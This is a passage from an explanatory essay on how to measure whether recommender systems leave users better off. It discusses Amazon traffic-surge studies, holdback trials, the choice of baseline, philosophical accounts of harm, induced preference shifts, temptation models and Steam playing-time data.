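Correlated demand can spoil this comparison too. In January 2013, George Saunders appeared on *The Colbert Report* to promote his book *Tenth of December*. Amazon's page for the book recommended his earlier ones, and some of the new visitors clicked on them. But the interview could have made viewers curious about all his books, and they might have found the earlier ones by searching. Sharma and colleagues therefore used only surges during which demand for the recommended products stayed flat.

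Their data came from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. It covers 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. A code in each web address showed how the visitor had reached the page, so the researchers could tell clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those from a search. The method has four steps:

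1. Find a surge. On one day, a product must get at least five times its typical daily visits, five times the previous day's visits and five times the average for the preceding week. The researchers found 4,774 such surges, affecting 4,126 products.
2. Check that direct visits to the recommended products stayed nearly flat. The researchers allowed these to vary by no more than 30% of the size of the surge, and about 90% of the surges passed.
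3. Divide the extra clicks on recommendations by the extra visits. Since direct demand for the recommended products did not rise, the extra visitors were probably not looking for them already, and the result is the rate at which the recommendations cause clicks.
4. Apply this rate to the product's ordinary traffic before the surge, and compare the result with the clicks that the recommendations actually got.

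Suppose a book's page gets 100 visits on an ordinary day, 12 of which lead to a click on a recommended book. A radio interview then raises visits to 1,100 for a day. Direct visits to the recommended book stay at 20, but clicks on the recommendation rise to 42. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and at least 9 come from people who would have found the book anyway.

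The real results were close to these. The causal rate was about 3%, which accounted for a quarter of the clicks before the surges. Sharma and colleagues conclude that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. Clicks on recommendations of all kinds made up about 30% of visits to the products in their data. If a quarter of those clicks were causal, recommendations produced about 8% of the visits, which fits the Latin American trial.

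They say "at least" for two reasons. The calculation treats all ordinary visitors as people who would not have found the recommended product alone. And if Amazon removed every recommendation from the site, people would presumably learn to search harder. But the true share might also be lower than 75%. Requiring flat demand favours recommended products that few people want, which pushes the causal rate down. Visitors in a surge may also differ from ordinary ones. Someone who follows a link from an interview may want only that book and have no interest in browsing. The 75% is better read as a central estimate than a firm minimum.

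The estimate also applies only to selected products, with popular items and ebooks overrepresented among those that had surges. It covers only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which was the same for every visitor. It measures page views because Amazon encrypted the purchase pages, so the researchers could not reliably identify purchases.

*Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) uses the same Amazon data, but its method does not need a dramatic surge. The method searches for periods when visits to a product and direct visits to the item recommended beside it vary independently. If a cold spell raised interest in both gloves and hats, visits to the gloves and direct visits to the hats would rise together, and the method would discard that period. It assumes that anything that makes people click on the recommended hat also makes at least some people go to it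 directly. The resulting sample was more representative of Amazon's catalogue, and the share of clicks that would have happened anyway ranged from 50% to 80%, depending on the type of product.

Both estimates are for Amazon in 2013 and 2014. Later estimates come from other services. They include those from the MovieLens trial and from Zielnicki and colleagues (2025), who used a statistical model of demand to estimate the baseline at Netflix.

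| Setting | Data from | Outcome | Share that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, surges | 2013–14 | Clicks on recommendations | At least 75% |
| Amazon, wider sample | 2013–14 | Clicks on recommendations | 50–80% |
| Department store | 2015 | Later views of recommended products | About 66% |
| Department store | 2015 | Later spending on recommended products | About 85% |
| MovieLens | 2021 | Recommended films watched | About 38% |

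The differences make sense, because a shopper already looking at women's tops will probably come across the popular ones anyway, and a shopper set on buying will look harder than one who is only browsing. MovieLens users go to the site to hear about films they might otherwise miss, and the trial drew on each user's top 750, most of which nobody would watch in six months. Since the share varies with conditions like these, a service has to measure its own.

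### What a trial can miss

A holdback gives the right baseline only if recommendations to one group do not affect the other group's behaviour, and often they do. If a user watches a recommended film and tells a friend in the holdback, the friend may watch it too, and the trial will understate the effect. If shoppers with recommendations buy the last coats in a popular size, shoppers in the holdback buy fewer coats than they would in a shop without recommendations, and the trial will overstate it. Bestseller lists, reviews and sellers' decisions about what to stock reflect everyone's purchases, including the prompted ones, so people in a small holdback still use a site that recommendations have shaped. Researchers can reduce these spillovers by assigning each town or circle of friends to a single group, but then they have far fewer units to compare.

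Slow effects are also hard to detect. People who lose their recommendations for nine weeks still have the tastes and habits they formed with them, and may not have had time to get better at searching. Someone who has received good suggestions for years, for example, may have stopped keeping a list of films to see. A longer trial would show more of these effects, but it would also withhold something useful from people for longer and make it harder to keep the groups separate. The department store recognised returning visitors partly by cookies, small files that a website leaves in the browser. People who deleted their cookies or switched to another device could end up in the other group, which makes the two groups' results look more alike than they should.

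Even where none of this applies, small effects demand very large samples. Suppose a fraction *p* of people buy something without recommendations, and we want to detect a change of *d* in that fraction. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

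In the department store, *p* was 0.06 and the difference between the groups was about 0.001. The formula gives 16 × 0.0564 ÷ 0.000001, or about 900,000 searches in each group. The trial had about 287,000, which gave it little more than a one in three chance of detecting a true difference of 0.001. It did detect a difference, but only just. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the effects it does detect tend to be exaggerated, because only the larger estimates pass the significance test. Some visitors also made several searches, so the sample contained less independent information than its size suggests.

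Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample required. Lee and Hosanagar's *When do Recommender Systems Work the Best?* reports a trial with 184,375 users of a large North American retailer, in which only some users saw recommendations. With equal groups and the same 6% purchase rate, a trial of that size could reliably detect a difference no smaller than about 0.3 percentage points, three times the difference in the department store.

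The effect of a recommendation is even harder to measure when the choice is rare. To detect a 10% rise in something that 6% of people do, a trial needs about 25,000 people in each group. If only one person in a thousand does it, the trial needs about 1.6 million in each group. Most people choose a degree course or a pension only a few times in their lives, yet one such choice can matter more to them than years of choosing films. Services therefore have the best evidence about frequent choices with low stakes.

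### Why an average does not reveal one person's choice

The gain is itself an average, so a trial provides the right kind of number for deciding what to show to a large group. It does not reveal what any particular user would have done. In the MovieLens trial, people watched about 32 of every 1,000 recommended films and 12 of every 1,000 control films. Very different effects on individuals could produce these same two numbers:

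| For every 1,000 films | If recommendations never put anyone off | If they put off everyone who would have watched |
|---|---|---|
| Watched either way | 12 | 0 |
| Watched only if recommended | 20 | 32 |
| Watched only if not recommended | 0 | 12 |
| Not watched either way | 968 | 956 |

In both columns, people watch 32 films with recommendations and 12 without. The second column is far-fetched for a site whose users come for suggestions, but recommendations can steer people away from an item. In the department store, the share of page views that led to a purchase of only the original product fell from 5.6% to 5.1% when the page displayed alternatives. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when recommendations change many choices, because the changes can cancel out.

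Even if we rule out the second column, so that viewers would have watched 12 of the 32 films anyway, we can't tell from the data which 12, because every viewer saw the recommendation and watched the film.

Researchers can take averages over smaller groups, such as people who have already seen the director's other films. A smaller group's average is likely to be closer to any one member's behaviour, but there are fewer people to estimate it from. For choices that recur often, a service can switch recommendations on and off at random for the same person over many evenings. This gives an average for that person, provided that a suggestion on Monday does not affect what they watch on Tuesday, but it does not show what they would have done on any given Monday. The method also does not work for choices people rarely make, such as picking a honeymoon hotel.

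A service could also ask people what they plan to choose before it recommends anything. This gives an answer for each person, but the question can alter the choice. In the MovieLens trial, exposure consisted only of a survey question about a film, and people later watched slightly more of the films they had been asked about. A stated plan is also only a prediction. Someone who plans to watch a documentary may well choose a comedy two hours later, even without a recommendation.

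## What should count as unaided?

Trials of recommenders differ in what they withhold. The department store withheld recommendations, so its trial can show what they add to an ordinary page. The mobile games shop still showed recommendations but did not personalise them, so its trial can show what personalisation adds. "Without the recommendation" could also mean that the user has a search box, last year's algorithm, a rival service or a friend's advice instead, or even that the recommender had never existed.

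### One suggestion, several gains

The user in the film example averages 7.7 on an evening without a recommendation and 8.35 when the service suggests film B, so the gain is 0.65. Suppose the service could show a bestseller list instead, and the list would raise this user's average to 8.2 because it usually includes something they like. Compared with the list, suggesting B adds only 0.15. Both figures are correct. The list, which is the same for everybody, would have provided 0.5 of the 0.65, and choosing for this user adds the remaining 0.15.

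The table gives invented figures for some other baselines, and treats every evening as being like this one.

| What the user would have instead | Welfare | Gain from the suggestion | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty slot | 7.70 | 0.65 | Should the service fill the slot tonight? |
| Film A in the slot | 7.85 | 0.50 | Should it keep this item? |
| A bestseller list | 8.20 | 0.15 | Is personalising worth its cost? |
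| Last year's algorithm | 8.30 | 0.05 | Should it keep this algorithm? |
| A rival service's suggestion | 8.25 | 0.10 | Should the user stay with this service? |
| A friend's advice | 8.50 | −0.15 | Should the user ask a friend instead? |
| A service built around search, with no recommender | 7.90 | 0.45 | Should the service keep the system at all? |

To decide whether to keep an item or an algorithm, a service should compare it with its likely replacement. For an item, on most sites, that is the next item on the list rather than a blank space. Most A/B tests compare algorithms this way, but a long run of successful tests can still mislead. If users would have been at 7.7 with no recommendations and the first version left them at 7.5, four successive improvements of 0.05 would only bring them back to 7.7.

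The hardest question to test is whether to keep the system. The table gives a service without a recommender 7.9 rather than 7.7, because such a service would probably have built better menus and its users would have kept reading reviews. People in a holdback have neither advantage, so their choices can't show how well people would choose on such a service.

The choice of baseline can reverse a decision when using the system has a downside. Suppose personalising requires the user to hand over their viewing history, and they value the lost privacy at 0.3 an evening. Film B is still worth suggesting if the alternative is nothing, since 0.65 − 0.3 leaves 0.35. But the bestseller list gives them 0.5 and needs no history, so they would be better off with the list.

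### Harm compared with what?

Philosophers have run into the same problem with the counterfactual comparative account, which judges whether an act benefits or harms someone by how well off they would otherwise have been. "Otherwise" means whatever would in fact have happened, which can be a very low standard. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme imagines that Jill punches a film star called Jack and wrecks his career. If she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead, so the account implies that the punch benefits him. A recommender can look good for the same reason. If a video feed leaves a user at 6, and they would otherwise have spent the evening on a rival feed that leaves them at 5, the gain is 1. That is a sound reason to prefer the feed to its rival, but a poor defence of the feed itself, because the user would have been 1.7 better off spending the evening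 with neither.

The standard can also be too high. In a well-known example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account counts the decision as a harm, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. By the same account, a service that was about to suggest film B but shows film A instead harms the user by 0.5, even though A leaves them slightly better off than no suggestion. De Villiers-Botha writes in *Harm* (2017) that the philosopher Ben Bradley considers the account the most plausible one available but fatally flawed because of cases like these. In 2012 Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with less problematic notions.

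Two groups responded in 2022 with formal definitions of harm, and both leave the baseline to whoever applies the definition. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares an act with a default action. The default is normally not to give people golf clubs, so keeping them harms nobody. If someone has paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and a shop assistant who refuses harms the buyer. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default level of welfare. An act is harmful only if it causes an outcome below that level when a better outcome was possible. Withholding a tip can therefore harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. By the same reasoning, a free website may owe its visitors no suggestions, while someone who pays a service to pick films could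 fairly complain about getting A.

Beckers and colleagues object to default actions with the case of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the definition doesn't count the reaction as harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default here is no treatment, because the question is what the drug did to the patient. Their answer works, but it relies on the person asking to choose the default well. A company that takes its current algorithm as the default will never find that the algorithm harms anyone, because it is comparing the algorithm with itself.

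Richens and colleagues also show that the difference in expected welfare between an act and its default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. In their example, half of untreated patients die. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

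The gain splits in the same way. Clip C, the tempting one worth 6, has a gain of −1.36. On 72% of evenings it replaces film A and leaves the user 2 points worse off, an expected harm of 1.44. On another 8% it replaces something worth 5 and adds a point, an expected benefit of 0.08. These figures assume that the user is equally likely to accept the clip whatever they would have watched. Two suggestions with the same gain can therefore differ in how often they make an evening worse. Someone who minds spoiling an evening more than missing a slightly better one may reasonably prefer the suggestion that does so less often, but a trial alone can't identify it, because it gives only averages.

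### Two services, one film

Suppose two streaming services suggest film B at the same moment, and this time the user is sure to watch it once they hear of it. The evening is worth 9 to them. It would also have been worth 9 if only one service had suggested the film, so each service's gain is zero. Without either suggestion, the evening would have been worth the usual 7.7, so the two services together add 1.3.

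This is a case of overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough by itself. In the standard example, two people independently shoot a third at the same instant, and either shot alone would have killed. The counterfactual account implies that neither harms the victim. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) examines the popular reply that the shots harm the victim together, even though neither does so separately. The simplest version counts a group of events as harmful if the person would have been better off had none of them happened, and no smaller group within it also passes that test. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby.

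Carlson and colleagues think the reply fails. They describe someone with a headache who takes two painkillers. One pill would have cured the headache, and the second adds only heartburn. Each pill leaves the person worse off than they would be without it, but taking both leaves them better off than taking neither. The best-known version of the reply, by the philosopher Neil Feit, also counts any group of harmful events as harmful, so it implies that taking the two pills is both harmful overall and beneficial overall, which is a contradiction.

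A similar thing happens if a second alert about film B irritates the user enough to leave them 0.2 worse off. With one alert they have 9, with two 8.8, and with none 7.7. Each alert has a gain of −0.2 when the other is also sent, while the pair has a gain of 1.1. These gains do not conflict when used to make decisions. A service that knows the other alert is coming should not send its own, and a user deciding whether to block both should leave them on. The gains conflict only if we want a single verdict on the pair that also reflects the verdict on each alert. Splitting the gain equally between the services might be a fair way to share the credit, but it would not help either one decide whether to send its alert.

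If the first suggestion prevents a later one, the first service gets the credit under the formal definitions. In the earlier example, a friend was about to suggest the same film. Richens and colleagues' method can hold fixed the fact that the friend never spoke, so the service's direct benefit is the full 1.3. This does not help with simultaneous suggestions, because the other service did make one. Under the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, each of those suggestions is only part of a joint cause.

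Thieme thinks the mistake is to compare every act with its own absence. If a gangster shoots a rival and blows him up at the same moment, the shooting makes no difference to the rival's welfare, but the killing does, and the killing is what we should assess. Thieme applies this only to one person's acts and leaves cases with several people for later work, so it does not yet settle the case of competing services. But it is useful to a single company that suggests film B both by email and on its home page. If the company tests removing each suggestion while keeping the other, it will find that neither adds anything, and it might scrap both. To measure what they add together, it also needs a group of users who get neither.

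Removing something from one person and removing it from everyone can also have opposite effects. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students who used TikTok or Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms made students better off. The result turned negative once the researchers counted the harm a platform does to people who are not on it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that users were willing to pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks. The most common reason they gave for using them anyway was fear of missing out. The study is about whole platforms, not their recommenders, but a holdback has the same limitation as the standard measure, because everyone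 outside it keeps their recommendations.

### When the baseline falls

The recommender can also change the baseline. Suppose that after a year the user has stopped reading reviews and remembering directors' names, and an unaided evening is now worth 6.5 instead of 7.7. The recommendations have become slightly worse too, so an aided evening has fallen from 8.35 to 8.0.

| | At first | After a year |
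|---|---|---|
| Welfare with recommendations | 8.35 | 8.00 |
| Welfare without them | 7.70 | 6.50 |
| Gain over the current baseline | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Gain over the baseline before adoption | 0.65 | 0.30 |

An accurate trial at the end of the year would measure a gain of 1.5, up from 0.65. But the user is 0.35 worse off than when they started using the system. The gain rose only because their unaided choices got worse faster than their aided ones. A company that rewarded its engineers for the measured gain would be rewarding them, in part, for making users worse at choosing on their own.

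The 1.5 is still the right measure of what this user would lose if the service switched off its recommendations tonight. The baseline from before adoption is better for asking whether adopting the system was a good idea, and on these figures it was, by 0.3. Even that baseline is imperfect, because people's choices would have changed over the year anyway. A growing catalogue might have made it harder to find something good, and experience might have made it easier. The ideal comparison is with similar people who never adopted the system, so a service that wants to measure dependence should withhold recommendations from some new users from their first day.

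Timing also matters when someone gives up a recommender. Suppose the user's aided evenings had fallen to 7.5, below the 7.7 they started with, and that without recommendations their own choices would start at 6.5 and improve by 0.1 an evening until they were back at 7.7. If they quit, their first evening would be a full point worse and their later evenings would eventually be 0.2 better, but they would need 39 evenings to break even. A one-month trial would therefore lead them to keep the recommender.

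The two kinds of comparison gave different results in a field experiment on the social network X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite change, partly because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. A trial that only withheld the algorithm from existing users would have missed most of its influence on their opinions. The experiment shows that withdrawing a recommender may not return people to where they were before it, but because it measured attitudes, it does not show whether they became worse at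 choosing for themselves.

### When everyone follows the recommender

Reliance can also make the recommendations worse. Yeung (2015), in *Do recommender systems benefit users?*, simulated 2,000 users who buy from 100 products. Each user has one taste, such as science fiction or thrillers, and each product suits one taste. Users choose a product to their own taste, without a recommendation, a fixed fraction of the time. Otherwise they take the recommender's suggestion, which is based on every user's current collection.

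With ten tastes, a random suggestion would suit the user one time in ten. When users seldom chose for themselves, the recommender did no better than that, because the purchases it was learning from were mostly its own earlier suggestions. As users made more of their own choices, one version of the recommender improved abruptly. In one set-up the threshold was about 0.73, so users had to make nearly three in four choices themselves before the suggestions became reliable. (Above the threshold they were perfect, which Yeung attributes to the simplification that everyone has a single taste.)

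The usual offline test did not detect the failure. The recommender ranked the hidden purchases highly because users had bought what it suggested, even though it ranked products that suited them no higher than products that didn't. When Yeung repeated the exercise with real film ratings from MovieLens, the offline score was highest where the true score was lowest.

We cannot use this model to judge whether a recommender is worth having, because its users always choose well when left alone. A suggestion can at best equal their own choice, and nobody discovers anything. The model does isolate one harm of dependence that a holdback would not detect, because withholding recommendations from a few people leaves almost all of the data unchanged. Yeung's remedy is to give extra weight to the products that people chose for themselves. When those counted double, the recommender needed fewer of them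 to become reliable.

### When the recommender changes what people like

So far we have assumed that the user's tastes stay the same. Suppose instead that someone first rates an opera at 4 and a comedy at 8, but after a year of opera recommendations rates the opera at 9 and the comedy at 7. Suggesting an opera tonight in place of a comedy is worth +2 by their present tastes and −4 by their old ones. The formula for the gain compares two choices by a single measure of welfare, u, and doesn't determine which year's tastes u should reflect.

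Engagement measures how well recommendations suit the user's current tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged. Doing so may even raise its score, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The paper proposes also scoring the same recommendations by the tastes the user began with and by those the user would have developed without the system. The second set accounts for changes in taste that would have happened anyway.

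Nobody can observe the tastes a user would have developed, so Carroll and colleagues approximate them with those of a user who sees random recommendations. They tested this on simulated users, whose tastes they could read directly. One recommender was designed to maximise engagement with the next choice only. Another used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole series of choices. A third used the same method to seek a high total across all three scores.

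| What the recommender maximised | Score by tastes at the time | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores in the long run | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-run engagement scored highest when its users' choices were judged by the tastes it had helped to create. Those choices had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes users began with. The third system scored far better on the other two measures, as expected, because it was trained on them, but its engagement was about 30% lower.

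Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a recommender would gain by changing people's tastes. The result therefore shows that a recommender can change tastes, but not how often real ones do. A real service would also have to infer tastes from choices. When Carroll and colleagues inferred the simulated users' tastes this way, some of the estimates were far off, but they still ranked the third system above the second.

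Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for having no recommender, because people without one hear about films from friends and reviewers, who do not pick at random. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare with a user who could take in the whole catalogue and fully control how their own tastes developed, but no such user exists. They therefore treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate. They accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes, since it would flag the new opera lover as readily as someone whose feed had given them a taste for conspiracy videos.

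## How can one tell whether a changed choice left the user better off?

In the film example, we know that suggesting clip C left the user worse off because we stipulated that the clip was worth 6 to them and film A was worth 8. A real service doesn't have these values. It can observe only that the user accepted the clip 80% of the time and film B half the time, and it could easily conclude that this user prefers clips.

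The economic theory of revealed preference supports that conclusion. It holds that someone who could have had either of two things and took one has shown that they prefer it. People usually know their own tastes better than observers do, and the method needs no surveys or expert opinion about what is good for them. But if choices always showed what was best for people, a recommendation that a user freely accepted could never leave them with a worse option than the one they gave up. Then u(c₁) would never be lower than u(c₀), and the gain could be negative only through wasted effort.

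Revealed preference can also give contradictory results when a service makes recommendations. Suppose the user knows about both A and C, and a trial shows that they watch A when the service suggests nothing and C when it suggests C. The first choice implies that they prefer A to C, and the second implies the opposite. As in the Netflix model, the viewing records can't show whether the suggestion helped the user or only caught their attention.

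*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports an experiment in which people shopped with either ordinary search or one of three chatbots, one of which was customised to steer them towards more expensive products. People with chatbots spent more, and those with the steering chatbot spent the most. Differences in perceived product quality did not explain the extra spending. If we judge by choices alone, we have to assume that these shoppers found things worth the extra money.

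### Working back from behaviour to preference

One response is to treat behaviour as evidence of what people want, not as a direct record of it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare the task to sonar, where a submarine commander has only the return times of sound waves and uses physics to work out distances. Inferring preferences when a recommender has only clicks and purchases similarly requires psychology. An inversion problem is any task whose goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record.

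The main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It keeps milk in stock and finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry orders large bags, and then more of them. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. More data of the same kind would only improve the pantry's predictions of what gets eaten.

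Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. Much of what people do is automatic. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that automatic choices are often good, and sometimes better than deliberate ones, especially in familiar situations where people have had practice. A problem arises when an automatic response differs from what the person would want on reflection, because a recommender trained on clicks learns the automatic response.

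Kleinberg and colleagues draw their evidence from a 2022 audit of two Facebook algorithms, News Feed, which ranked posts, and People You May Know, which suggested new friends. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers accounted for how interested users were in the posts. An audit in India found the same pattern for religion. Yet users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The friend suggestions did not show this bias, and Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to people choosing friends more deliberately than they scroll through posts. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone is weak evidence for this explanation. A laboratory experiment also supports it, because people appeared to show more bias under time pressure.

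Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. If many people click on a type of post but few read it to the end or comment on it, the clicks are probably a poor guide to its value. A service could also survey a small sample of users about what they want, work out how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use that to infer what other users want. But even commenting is partly automatic, so a service has to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate what people would choose with full deliberation. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the psychological models needed for this mostly do not exist yet.

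### A model of temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose a simple model of this kind. Each item has an enrichment value, *u*, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, *v*, which is its immediate appeal. When choosing, the user picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much enrichment counts. The user's later rating of an item depends on a similar score with a higher λ, because people presumably reflect more when rating than when choosing.

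Suppose λ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, which are typical values in the paper's simulations. We give film A and clip C the enrichment values from the earlier example and add temptation values.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 8 | 4 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Clip C | 6 | 9 | 8.25 | 6.75 |

The user chooses C but rates A higher. The ratings understate the difference because temptation affects them too. If the service knew both weights, it could recover the true values. For the clip, 0.25u + 0.75v = 8.25 and 0.75u + 0.25v = 6.75, so u = 6 and v = 9. In practice, the service has to estimate the weights as well.

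Recommending the most enriching items doesn't solve the problem, because people may not choose them. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later, then saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. They therefore include what the user does after turning down a suggestion when they calculate its average enrichment, as we did for the film evening. They prove that, if the service knows everything except which outside activity is available at the moment, the best policy is always to suggest the item with the highest average. They also show that adding one item to a list can make a user worse off by any amount, if the item is tempting enough and bad enough.

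In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method provided more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. The ranking of the other methods depended on what users would otherwise have done. When the alternative was something like online gambling, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because even cat videos kept people from gambling. When the alternative was more like studying for an exam, the best suggestion could be a dull one, because the student would ignore it and go back to studying.

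The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these results do not show that real people do. Another test used real film ratings from MovieLens but had to simulate which films users were offered, and it assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The method also cannot work from people's choices alone, because it requires knowing how enriching their outside activities are on average. Anwar and colleagues suggest using short surveys to find this out.

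### What people would pay

Consumer surplus, the most that people would pay for something minus what they do pay, measures the gain in money. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a model to many choices. If shoppers regularly pay $20 more for a chair in solid wood, researchers can infer from the model that the wood is worth at least $20 to them. This method still relies on revealed preference, but uses prices to measure how strong the preference is.

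The experiment in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, in which shoppers searched more and bought more, took place at the furniture retailer Wayfair. The paper also infers from its model that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit, even though shoppers gained overall.

Another experiment at Wayfair provides evidence that depends less on a model. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, randomly assigned 9 million shoppers to personalised or bestseller rankings between January 2020 and December 2021. (Zuber worked for Wayfair.) Shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a product after buying it and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Both results suggest that they were happier with what they bought. Returns are an imperfect measure because some people will keep a sofa they dislike to avoid the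 trouble of sending it back. If personalised rankings also change who buys, some of the difference in returns may come from differences between the two groups of buyers.

Korganbekova and Zuber still needed a model to estimate consumer welfare in dollars. They estimated it at $25 when the site could use shoppers' full browsing histories, and at $18 to $20 under browser privacy rules that hide part of the history. These figures exclude any value shoppers place on privacy itself. The comparison also holds prices fixed, although sellers may raise prices once the rankings bring them customers who are more interested in their products.

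A more basic problem is that a recommendation can change what people are willing to pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes experiments in which people saw randomly assigned song recommendations. The recommendations affected how much they would pay, even after the researchers accounted for their preferences. Suppose someone would have paid 80 cents for a song that costs $1, but would pay $1.20 after seeing a glowing recommendation. Buying the song leaves them 20 cents better off by the new figure and 20 cents worse off by the old one.

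Researchers can avoid this by asking people about their preferences first. Before seeing products in different orders, 8,009 people in the UK government's *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* stated their preferences for headphones and how much they would pay. But the amount people give beforehand is not always the better measure. If someone learns from a recommendation that a pair of headphones really does cancel noise, they have good reason to pay more for it than they said they would. Random song recommendations contain no such information, so we can treat their effect as an error.

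What people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A student and a surgeon may enjoy a chair equally, but the surgeon will probably pay more for it, so a service that maximises total surplus will tend to favour its richer customers.

### What people use after they buy

A purchase shows what somebody expected to like, and later use gives some idea of whether they were right. Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel (2025), in *The welfare cost of imperfect consumer information*, studied 50,000 users of the video-game shop Steam, which records how long people play each game. The study covered 100 popular games and users who owned at least 20 of them. On average, these users owned about 34 of the games, had spent $508 on them and played them for 2,166 hours. They spent much of that money on games they hardly played. If they had known in advance how long they would play each game, they could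 have had 90% of their playing time for 40% of what they spent.

That calculation covers only games people bought. To find out what they had missed, Reimers and colleagues had to estimate how long each user would have played the games they did not own:

1. They predicted these hours from the playing time of users with similar habits.
2. They added errors like those in their predictions for games that people did own. Without this step, the predictions would have looked perfect.
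3. They ranked the games for each user by price per hour of play, which is the order in which a fully informed buyer would choose them.
4. They used a model of how people trade off playing time against other spending to work out how many games each user would buy, and how much better off they would be.

With full information, the average user would spend about half as much, play more and be $626 better off, which is more than they had spent on all their games. Avoiding purchases that turned out badly accounts for almost 40% of this benefit, and the rest comes from games they would have enjoyed but never bought. If people followed a good personalised prediction, they would get about 40% of the full benefit.

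These estimates measure what better information could add to people's existing choices on Steam, not what Steam's recommender adds. They also assume that everyone paid a game's average price, although many people buy games on sale and may not mind leaving a $3 game unplayed. Reimers and colleagues checked other assumptions about prices, returns and playing time, and still found large benefits.

The most important assumption is that an hour of one game is worth as much as an hour of any other. There is some support for using hours, because people were more likely to give a bad review to games they had played little for the price. When Reimers and colleagues let the value of an hour vary from game to game, the extra play that users could have had for the same money fell from 94% to a still large 60%. But a four-hour game can be the best thing someone plays all year, and someone can play another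 game for 500 hours and wish they had stopped after 50. Hours of play are better evidence than a purchase, but like other measures of engagement, they can overstate the value of a product that is hard to put down.

### When two yardsticks disagree

In one case from the Steam data, the user gains by one measure and loses by another. If a recommender only warned people off games they would regret buying and never suggested new ones, the average user in Reimers and colleagues' model would buy about 12 of the games instead of 34.

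| Yardstick | Average change per user |
|---|---|
| Playing time | −299 hours (−13.8%) |
| Consumer surplus | +$245 |

The warnings greatly increase consumer surplus, although a service that judged itself by playing time would conclude that they had harmed its users. Playing time ignores the money saved. Users would spend $339 less and lose hours of play worth $94 to them by the model's estimate, so their surplus would rise by $245. By that estimate, each lost hour was worth about 31 cents to users, who had been paying about $1.13 for it.

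Consumer surplus is the better measure here, because most people could use $339 to buy something they want more than 299 hours of games they don't much like. But this holds only if the model's estimate of an hour's value is roughly right. If the lost hours were worth more than $1.13 each, perhaps because people spent them playing with friends, the warnings would have left users worse off by both measures.

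A subscription service can't use savings of this kind to detect the problem, because another hour of use costs the user no extra money. The user gives up time instead, and the service would need to know how they would otherwise have spent it.

### Tasks with a known better answer

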